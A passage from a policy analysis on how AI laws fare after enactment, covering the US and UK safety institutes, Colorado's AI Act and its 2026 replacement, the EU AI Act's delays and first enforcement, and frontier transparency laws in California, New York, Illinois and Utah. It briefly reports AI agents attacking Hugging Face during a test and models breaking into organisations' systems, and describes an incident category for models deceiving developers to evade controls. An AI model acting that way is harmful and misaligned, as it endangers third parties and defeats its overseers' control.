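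AISI also seems to have got more out of its access. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. This may understate CAISI's contribution, since its testers work partly in classified settings and could have reported faults privately. Even so, outsiders can learn more from AISI's findings because they are published.

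The British institute is also closer to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. So a voluntary body without a statute can have influence, as long as ministers want its advice. CAISI's weakness in 2026 came at least partly from choices about money, publication and leadership that another administration might have made differently.

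But AISI has not faced the same political test, because Labour inherited a project it broadly supported, whereas Republicans had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI policy. CAISI's survival is therefore more impressive, and AISI's stability is weaker evidence of what would happen under a prime minister who wanted to close it. The British institute's good standing also has not led to the law on powerful models that the government promised in 2024.

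### A body that lasted, with few means of influence

The AI Safety Institute's record in 2025 and 2026 favours the modest case. The institute outlived the executive order, kept its core work of testing models for national security dangers, and signed agreements with more developers than it had under Biden. Patashnik cited a low yearly risk of termination for federal programmes, so surviving two years is unremarkable in itself, but it is better evidence that the institute did so under an administration that had promised to undo its predecessor's policy. However, the administration achieved much of what it wanted by changing the institute's mission.

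The institute's purpose survived less completely. It continued to help officials understand models. But if it was also meant to give the public and Congress an independent account of the dangers, the White House ended much of that in June 2026 without closing an office or cutting a budget. Researchers who study the durability of programmes mostly count closures, amendments and changes in funding, so they would have missed this.

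CAISI influenced bills more than it influenced the administration's decisions about releases. In 2026, legislators could name an existing office, with testers and company agreements, to receive developers' reports of serious incidents, and the broader House draft did so. A senator writing the same clause in 2023 would have had to create the office first. This supports the modest strategy, but only if the clause becomes law. CAIP instead wanted a binding law to create the office, an approach that has had no comparable test because Congress has not passed such a law.

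The centre has had an unusual range of defenders. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, Budd defended its publications, and members of both parties voted to make it permanent. Pierson's work on policy feedback would predict that a programme gains some supporters of this kind after a few years. But the companies benefit from a friendly office that helps them deal with the rest of government, whether or not it publishes critical findings, so a developer may support a larger CAISI budget for years and still oppose the first bill that lets the centre demand access to a model.

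## 2024 to 2026: two broad AI laws after enactment, in Colorado and the European Union

CAISI could not compel developers to do anything, so its survival is weak evidence about how long binding duties last. Colorado's AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, both enacted in 2024, provide better evidence because they placed binding duties on a wide range of organisations. In both places, legislators replaced or postponed the broadest duties before they took effect.

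Colorado's act dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and it had no special rules for the most capable models. Much of the European act concerns similar "high-risk" uses, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. A separate part covers general-purpose models, including those of frontier developers. Preventing catastrophe was not the main purpose of either law, and only the European rules for general-purpose models bear directly on frontier safety. Both laws are still useful for judging how durable broad AI legislation is.

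### Colorado's two years of delay

Colorado's legislature passed its act in four weeks, from 10 April to 8 May 2024. The main sponsor, Democratic Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, drew on a Connecticut bill that failed after that state's governor reportedly threatened a veto. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed the act on 17 May "with reservations". He urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. Earlier that month he had said he was comfortable with the bill because its late effective date left "ample time for any improvements", The Colorado Sun (2024) reported.

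In the American Financial Services Association's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a letter sent a week after the signing, 16 organisations opposed to the act agreed with him that the state should use the time before the start date to change it. They represented hospitals, lenders, advertisers and payment companies as well as technology firms. One supporter, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the Sun that the act's enforcement provisions were very weak, though he thought the act was as good as he could have hoped for.

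In June, less than a month after the act became law, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised in a joint letter to revise it, as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Polis had signed the act, Rodriguez had sponsored it and Weiser would enforce it, so companies had good reason to wait before deciding whether to hire compliance staff.

Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In August Polis put the act on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to close a $750 million gap in the state budget. He worried about the act's cost to state and local governments as well as businesses, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* counts four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Negotiators reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it had collapsed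 by the next morning. The Colorado Sun (2025) described shouting in the halls of the Capitol. The legislature then moved the start date to 30 June 2026 and left the act's duties unchanged.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is a protected form of expression. The Justice Department, which President Trump had ordered to challenge state AI laws, joined the suit on 24 April. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department claimed that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It argued that developers would have to treat people differently by race or sex to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, and that the act allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity.

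Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Weiser also said he would not enforce the act that summer. No court decided whether the act was constitutional.

Rodriguez introduced a replacement on 1 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, both within nine days of its introduction, according to the official bill record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it.

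The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but they cannot explain why the state wanted a new law, because its leaders had promised one almost two years before xAI sued. Political turnover, the main predictor in Berry and colleagues' work, cannot explain it either, because the same governor signed both laws and the same senator sponsored them.

### The old duties and the new ones

The table compares two Colorado General Assembly laws, using the official summary of the first, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the text of the second, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). A deployer is an organisation that uses the software, such as an employer or a bank.

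| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination | Tell people about the software and its part in decisions |
| Developers' documents | Give deployers what they need to assess the system's impact, and publish a summary of high-risk systems | Give deployers the intended uses, types of training data, known limits and instructions |
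| Deployers' own checks | Run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and review it every year | Keep records for three years |
| Notice to consumers | Tell them when a system plays a substantial part in an important decision | Tell them beforehand, and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days |
| Human review | Offer an appeal, if technically feasible | Offer a review, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
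| Discrimination discovered | Report it to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct the violation |

The replacement mostly removed the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination. An applicant rejected by a system will get an explanation and perhaps a human review, but the employer need not test whether the system rejects too many people like her. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The sponsors defended the replacement as a balance between protecting consumers and sparing businesses an onerous burden, according to Colorado Senate Democrats'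 *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

The change also removed a link between voluntary standards and binding law. The 2024 act gave a legal defence to companies that followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as NIST's, and corrected violations they found. This would have given companies a reason to follow a standard they could otherwise ignore. The replacement has no such defence.

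Some provisions point the other way. The new law confirms that a developer can be liable under existing discrimination law when a customer uses its software as intended, and it voids contracts that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else. The requirement to give companies 60 days to correct a violation ends in 2030. Colorado will also have binding disclosure rules that it lacked before 2024, which an advocate of ambitious bills could count as a gain from starting with one. But the legislature expected enforcement to take little extra work and gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

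### Europe's separate timetables

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to begin in stages. Duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or assessing credit, were also due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products in August 2027.

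All providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documents, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for openly released models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, must also test them for dangerous weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. These additional duties make this part of the act ambitious. They resemble the safety duties in SB 1047 but do not include its annual outside audit.

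In November 2025 the Commission proposed a law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to amend the act. Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, a week before Polis signed Colorado's replacement. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products to 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. Leaseurope's interest in the dates suggests that the high-risk rules reach well beyond AI developers.

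The EU also exempted machinery from some overlapping rules after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. But the same law added new prohibitions and expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. The next table compares the waiting period for each set of duties and what happened to those duties. For the EU, the period starts on the day the act entered into force.

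| Duties | Planned wait | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado: high-risk systems | 20 months | Postponed by five months, then replaced |
| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | 24 months | Postponed by 16 months |
| EU: high-risk AI in products | 36 months | Postponed by 12 months |
| EU: general-purpose models | 12 months | Began on time |
| EU: Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 24 months | Began on time |

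### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

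The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered model safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

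That second group suggests that a duty may achieve little before anyone can enforce it. The duty to publish a summary had applied for a year, yet dozens of companies had not published one. Some may have had a lawful reason, because models released before August 2025 have extra time to comply. Larger developers had done more to prepare. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral had all signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing that they meet the legal duties.

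The AI incidents of summer 2026 made the questions about safety more urgent. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* lists both developers among the companies Brussels questioned. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

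The Commission was still reviewing the answers in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not mean that any company broke the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The act's strongest powers will remain untested until the AI Office orders a developer to change or withhold a profitable model and the developer obeys.

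### Why some duties survived

A delay between a law's enactment and its taking effect gives opponents time to organise and leaves the law with few defenders. Policy feedback, as Pierson describes it, depends on people receiving a benefit that they would miss. Colorado repealed its act before any rejected applicant had used the appeal right or any auditor's business depended on the annual reviews, so nobody lost a benefit they already relied on. Opponents could also point to costs that nobody had yet been able to measure.

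But the European dates complicate this explanation. The act set the same waiting period for the Commission's enforcement power and for the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, yet only the high-risk duties were postponed. One difference is that the general-purpose duties the Commission would enforce had already applied for a year. Developers had written documents and signed the code of practice, so a postponement would have saved them less. The length of the wait may matter less than whether companies have started to comply.

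The number of organisations affected is another possible explanation. Duties on many firms should draw more opponents than duties on a few, and those opponents will be harder to dismiss as one industry protecting itself. Critics of Colorado's law included hospitals, lenders and, by January 2026, a group of mayors (Complete Colorado, 2026). Several of these sectors later won accommodations. The Colorado Hospital Association signed the 2024 letter, and the replacement law exempts health-care organisations from most duties outside employment. Lenders can meet its notice requirements with notices they already send under federal law. In Europe, too, the delayed duties were those that reached employers, banks and manufacturers, while the duties that were not delayed applied to a much smaller group of model providers.

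Other evidence from Colorado does not fit this explanation well. Rodriguez said that business, labour, consumer and education groups had all accepted the August 2025 deal, and that it collapsed because "big tech didn't like the deal", as Denver7 quoted him. He had an interest in blaming companies outside the state, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, replied that the proposal "fell short", according to Kiowa County Press. If Rodriguez was right, a few large companies blocked an agreement that the many smaller ones were willing to accept. A single developer brought the suit against the act, with the federal government's support. Workday, whose human resources software is the kind of product the act covered, congratulated Polis on signing it.

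In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the general-purpose and the high-risk duties. The EU postponed only the high-risk duties, by 12 to 16 months. That result is consistent with narrow duties being easier to defend, but other explanations are possible. The technical standards that companies needed to meet the high-risk rules were late, whereas the code of practice for general-purpose models was ready. European politicians may also have been more willing to burden American developers than German manufacturers. The summer's incidents would have made a later retreat harder, but they cannot be the reason the general-purpose duties kept their dates, because negotiators had settled the amending law in May.

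Two laws are too few to separate these causes. The duties on many firms were also the ones that concerned discrimination and product safety, needed detailed standards and had not yet taken effect, and any of those features might have made them fragile. Colorado and the EU also differ in almost every relevant institution. The Commission must propose any amendment to the AI Act, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to it, while Colorado replaced its act in two weeks.

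The comparison also leaves out bills that never became law. Covering few companies may help a law last after enactment, but California's SB 1047 would have bound only a handful of developers and still met enough opposition that the governor vetoed it.

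## 2025 and 2026: state transparency laws and the step to audits

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener introduced a much less demanding bill, SB 53, in early 2025. It initially kept two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The state Senate passed that version 37–0 in May. The vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier developers, because the bill did not yet require them to publish safety plans or report incidents.

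### From the expert group's report to the signed law

Newsom's expert group published its final report in June 2025 and described its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents, and that employees who raise concerns get broader legal protection. In July, Wiener added similar duties to SB 53.

The group had not endorsed any bill, but its report gave Wiener a political advantage he had lacked in 2024. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter from the bill's supporters that matched the bill's main provisions to passages in the report. Newsom had commissioned the report, and one of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had campaigned against SB 1047, so Newsom would have found it harder to say that the new bill was not informed by evidence.

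The July version was the strongest, and legislators weakened it on 29 August and again on 5 September. The table draws on the official list of changes in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) and on reporting by the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation.

| | July 2025 | Signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
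| Yearly revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changing which developers are covered | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Theft of a model | Report it if it could create safety risks | Report it if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
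| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Lowering the casualty figure was the only change that made the bill stricter. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group. But his staff would not say who had asked for particular deletions, so outsiders cannot tell whether Newsom would have signed a bill that kept the audits.

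The Assembly passed the final text of SB 53 by 57 votes to 7. The Senate agreed to it on 13 September by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 1047 had passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, so the weaker bill gained support only in the Assembly. Organised opposition shrank much more. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047, while the Senate's analysts listed eight business groups against SB 53. The analysts listed CAIP among the bill's supporters, although the group had shut down most of its work in June.

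Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His signing statement called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The San Francisco Public Press identified five such companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

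Each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally, normally every three months.

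All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who handle critical safety risks if they report serious dangers. The attorney general can ask a court to impose a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

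A developer must also follow the framework it has published. This turns a company's promises into legal duties, which partly answers Green-Lowe's complaint that companies can break voluntary commitments without penalty. But a developer can drop a commitment by rewriting its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Developers also have an incentive to make vague promises, since it is easier to show that they kept them.

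In SB 53, Wiener gave up SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care, its ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its requirements for a yearly audit and the ability to shut a model down. He also gave up the special power that SB 1047 would have given the attorney general to seek damages and court orders against a developer. A company with poor safeguards can comply with SB 53 by describing them accurately and sticking to them.

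California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, and a much smaller share for larger companies. The EU's ceiling is at least 3 per cent of turnover. California's fine is for failing to publish, report or follow the framework, and SB 53 leaves people who suffer harm free to sue under other laws. The San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 a life, which it calculated by dividing the $1 million by 50 deaths, is therefore misleading.

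Wiener gained a binding law that took effect on time, on 1 January 2026. It also covered some matters that voluntary commitments had left to each company, such as regular reports to the state on internal use, where Helen Toner had warned that many of the worst risks arise.

### The first year of SB 53

There is little official evidence on whether companies have complied. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce reports on incidents, and the attorney general must produce reports on whistleblowers. Both must combine the reports they receive and remove identifying details. Because only five companies are subject to the full duties, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

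The state's preparations were also incomplete at the start. The Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its reporting system and was offering contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, an early 2026 guide for company lawyers. The state justice department had estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without extra money. That estimate probably overstates its costs under the final law, because it was based on an earlier version that sent incident reports to the attorney general.

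A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it is to establish a violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 strengthened the group's complaint, which would previously have been about a broken promise. But companies write these frameworks themselves, and ambiguous wording can leave them room to dispute what they are required to do.

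Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had predicted this sort of difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The definition of an incident is another weakness. Stealing a model, or losing control of one, counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that category excludes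 tests designed to elicit such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers could therefore have no duty to report a serious warning, even though legislators would want reports mainly for early warnings.

It is also hard to say how much SB 53 changed what companies do. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that publishing a safety framework was already an industry practice among the major developers, though not all of them reported consistently. The clearest changes are legal: deadlines, a ban on false statements and a penalty. A fair test would compare each company's frameworks and model reports from before and after January 2026 to see whether the later ones contain commitments the company had previously avoided.

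Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) called SB 53 a "critical first step" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, but said California still needed better ways to evaluate developers and enough information about serious incidents. They also listed basic choices that would determine how well the law works, including how detailed a framework must be. Their optimism deserves some caution because one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group that inspired SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic.

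### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped the RAISE Act with SB 53 and a Michigan bill in a shift from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047. But the RAISE Act kept more of SB 1047's substance than SB 53 did.

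The bill would have required large developers to have appropriate safeguards before releasing a frontier model, and barred them from releasing one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Unlike the final SB 53, the bill would have required them to report some incidents before anyone was hurt, if there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". State officials could have read most of the material that developers removed from their published safety plans. Fines could have reached $30 million for repeated violations.

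Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the duty to have adequate safeguards in place before release, and the detailed requirement for test records. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

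The amended act is still stronger than California's SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish yearly reports. SB 53 created no such office. An office with its own staff can learn which duties work badly and ask for better ones, as the food and drug officials of the 1930s did.

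Even so, the New York case is a problem for the stepwise strategy. SB 53 gave Hochul a text that a large Democratic state had already adopted and that companies would have to follow anyway, so asking for more could look like needless duplication. California's weak first law became an upper limit in New York, even though no federal law imposed one. This may still have been the best available result, since Hochul could have vetoed the bill if she had found no acceptable compromise. Nobody can know whether she would have accepted a stronger act if California had not acted first.

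### Audits return

Illinois went further than California and New York. Its SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to an overview by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The mandatory audits make the law ambitious, although it otherwise relies on the same safety frameworks and incident reports as the other two states' laws.

The audits address ARI's complaint that nobody systematically checks whether developers do what they say. But a compliance audit checks only whether a company followed its own plan, so an auditor could approve a company that faithfully carried out a poor one. CAIP wanted a broader audit that would have judged whether the safeguards were adequate.

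California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813, written by Sen. Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent audits that can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

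The CBS account describes rules for auditing and auditors, not a yearly audit that every frontier developer must buy, even though the headline uses the word "requiring". In that respect, the two laws resemble the groundwork that advocates of modest legislation want, which is a supply of qualified auditors before anyone compels companies to hire them. The laws could also reduce the risk that developers would shop for lenient auditors under CAIP's plan.

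California did require audits in another field that month. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with a user. The legislature was evidently willing to require audits when the harm was familiar and the victims were children.

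The table compares the laws and bills, including the first version of the RAISE Act and the Utah bill discussed below.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Main duties and largest fine | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish model reports, report incidents within 15 days. Fine of up to $1 million per violation | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
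| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Large developers, including of some models derived from frontier models | Have safeguards before release, release no model with unreasonable risk, publish a safety plan, report incidents. Fine of up to $30 million | Amended before it took effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours. Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
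| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Have a safety framework, report incidents, undergo a yearly independent audit of compliance | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Independent audits of AI systems and models | Sets a framework for checking compliance with state law | Signed September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Creates a registry and standards of independence, transparency and integrity | Signed September 2026 |
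| Utah HB 286 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties from $500 million in revenue | Publish safety and child protection plans, report incidents within 15 days | Died in 2026 |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Its author, John Bailey, had welcomed the veto of SB 1047 two years earlier, but he had also called for more transparency then, so his position may not have changed much. Even so, his support shows that a transparency law can appeal to some people who opposed a duty of care.

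Connecticut took a smaller step. Tam describes its law as focused on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblower protection. The law is thus close to the version of SB 53 that California's Senate passed unanimously in May 2025.

The Illinois audit duty is the strongest provision here to become law, but it has not been tested. Colorado's experience suggests that a two-year wait gives companies time to seek a delay. But the Illinois duty covers far fewer companies, and by 2028 they will have had practice complying with the California and New York laws. Both facts might help the duty survive, as similar conditions may have helped the European rules for general-purpose models.

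### A transparency bill that failed in Utah

Utah's HB 286 borrowed much of California's structure, including the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue cutoff and the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Rep. Doug Fiefia, its Republican author and a former Google sales manager, added a requirement for child protection plans. It would have applied to chatbots with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue.

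The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The failure of HB 286 counts against the idea that an advocate can reliably pass a bill by asking for less. The bill had no audits and no duty of care, and its main requirements were already law in California. The White House objected to the state regulating frontier developers at all, so Fiefia could not have resolved the objection by removing a few duties. The bill failed even though he had also included child safety, one of the subjects that President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws said the federal government should leave to the states.

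In June, after the bill had failed, Fiefia won the Republican primary for a state Senate seat, beating the sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI policy and still win a nomination easily. It does not measure support for his position on AI, because primary voters may have had many reasons for choosing him.

Utah also does not prove that federal pressure stopped state lawmaking in general. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. But 61 per cent of states under full Republican control had passed at least one AI law, not far below the 69 per cent of states under full Democratic control. Federal pressure may have affected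 which subjects legislators chose more than whether they acted. Brennen found a shift towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and the December order had directed federal officials to leave the first two to the states.

### Does the sequence support the stepwise strategy?

Supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act had different reasons for backing them. In *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, an online forum discussion, one participant doubted that either law would do much alone and asked what the next steps were supposed to be. Such a law might be mainly symbolic, do a little good by itself, or prepare for something stronger. One respondent favoured the last explanation, arguing that these bills establish catastrophic risk from very large training runs as something governments regulate, and that the benefit will come once outside auditors can reliably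 tell whether a model is dangerous.

The reuse of legal text fits that account. SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations reappeared in SB 53, HB 286 and the amended RAISE Act, and SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold spread to Utah and New York. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), a June 2026 House draft would apply the states' emerging approach nationwide. Reusing a tested structure makes drafting easier because legislators can argue about additions instead of inventing a structure. But they may also copy its faults, such as a computing threshold that becomes a poor guide to danger or a narrow definition of an incident.

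The fate of audits offers further support. SB 1047 would have started them in 2026. The July version of SB 53 delayed them until 2030, and the final version dropped them. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported Wiener's February 2026 prediction that audits could return under California's next governor. Newsom himself signed the two auditing laws seven months after that prediction, and Illinois chose a start date two years earlier than the 2030 date dropped from SB 53.

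Company positions also shifted. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat any developer that followed federal or international rules as complying with state law. SB 53 allows something similar only for incident reporting, and only if the state approves a federal rule that is at least as strict. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI was proposing that Congress write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. A company that already has to comply in California gives up less by supporting the same duties nationally. It may also hope that a federal law will stop states from adding more, so its support does not necessarily mean it will accept a stronger law later.

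The timing raises doubts about how much the first laws led to the later ones. Illinois enacted its audit requirement, and California its two auditing laws, before the first official reports under SB 53 were due. Legislators could read the companies' published frameworks, but they did not have the state's summary of incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents disclosure as a source of information for future policy, as did other supporters. But if SB 53 helped legislators pass stronger laws in 2026, it must have done so mostly by providing a model and reassuring politicians that such a law would not drive companies away.

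California's audit bills also did not start as a response to SB 53, since McNerney and Bauer-Kahan introduced them in early 2025, months before Newsom signed it. Illinois had no weaker frontier law of its own to strengthen, and instead copied and extended another state's work. This is encouraging for advocates who can campaign in many states, but it is different from a legislature learning from its first law and strengthening it. New York's legislators did return to their own law within months, but they weakened it.

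Another explanation for the stronger laws is that AI had become more alarming. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable change in the policy debate after Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. The security incidents followed that summer, and California passed its auditing bills at the end of August, when both were still recent. Kingdon's account would predict this result whether or not SB 53 had passed, because specialists had bills ready and events made politicians want them.

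Both explanations can be true, because incidents can create demand for a law whose text comes from an earlier one. But they have different implications for what advocates should do next. If the earlier laws mattered most, advocates should get weak bills passed wherever they can. If the incidents mattered most, a well-drafted audit bill might have done as well without the earlier laws, and the years spent on transparency achieved less than they seem to have.

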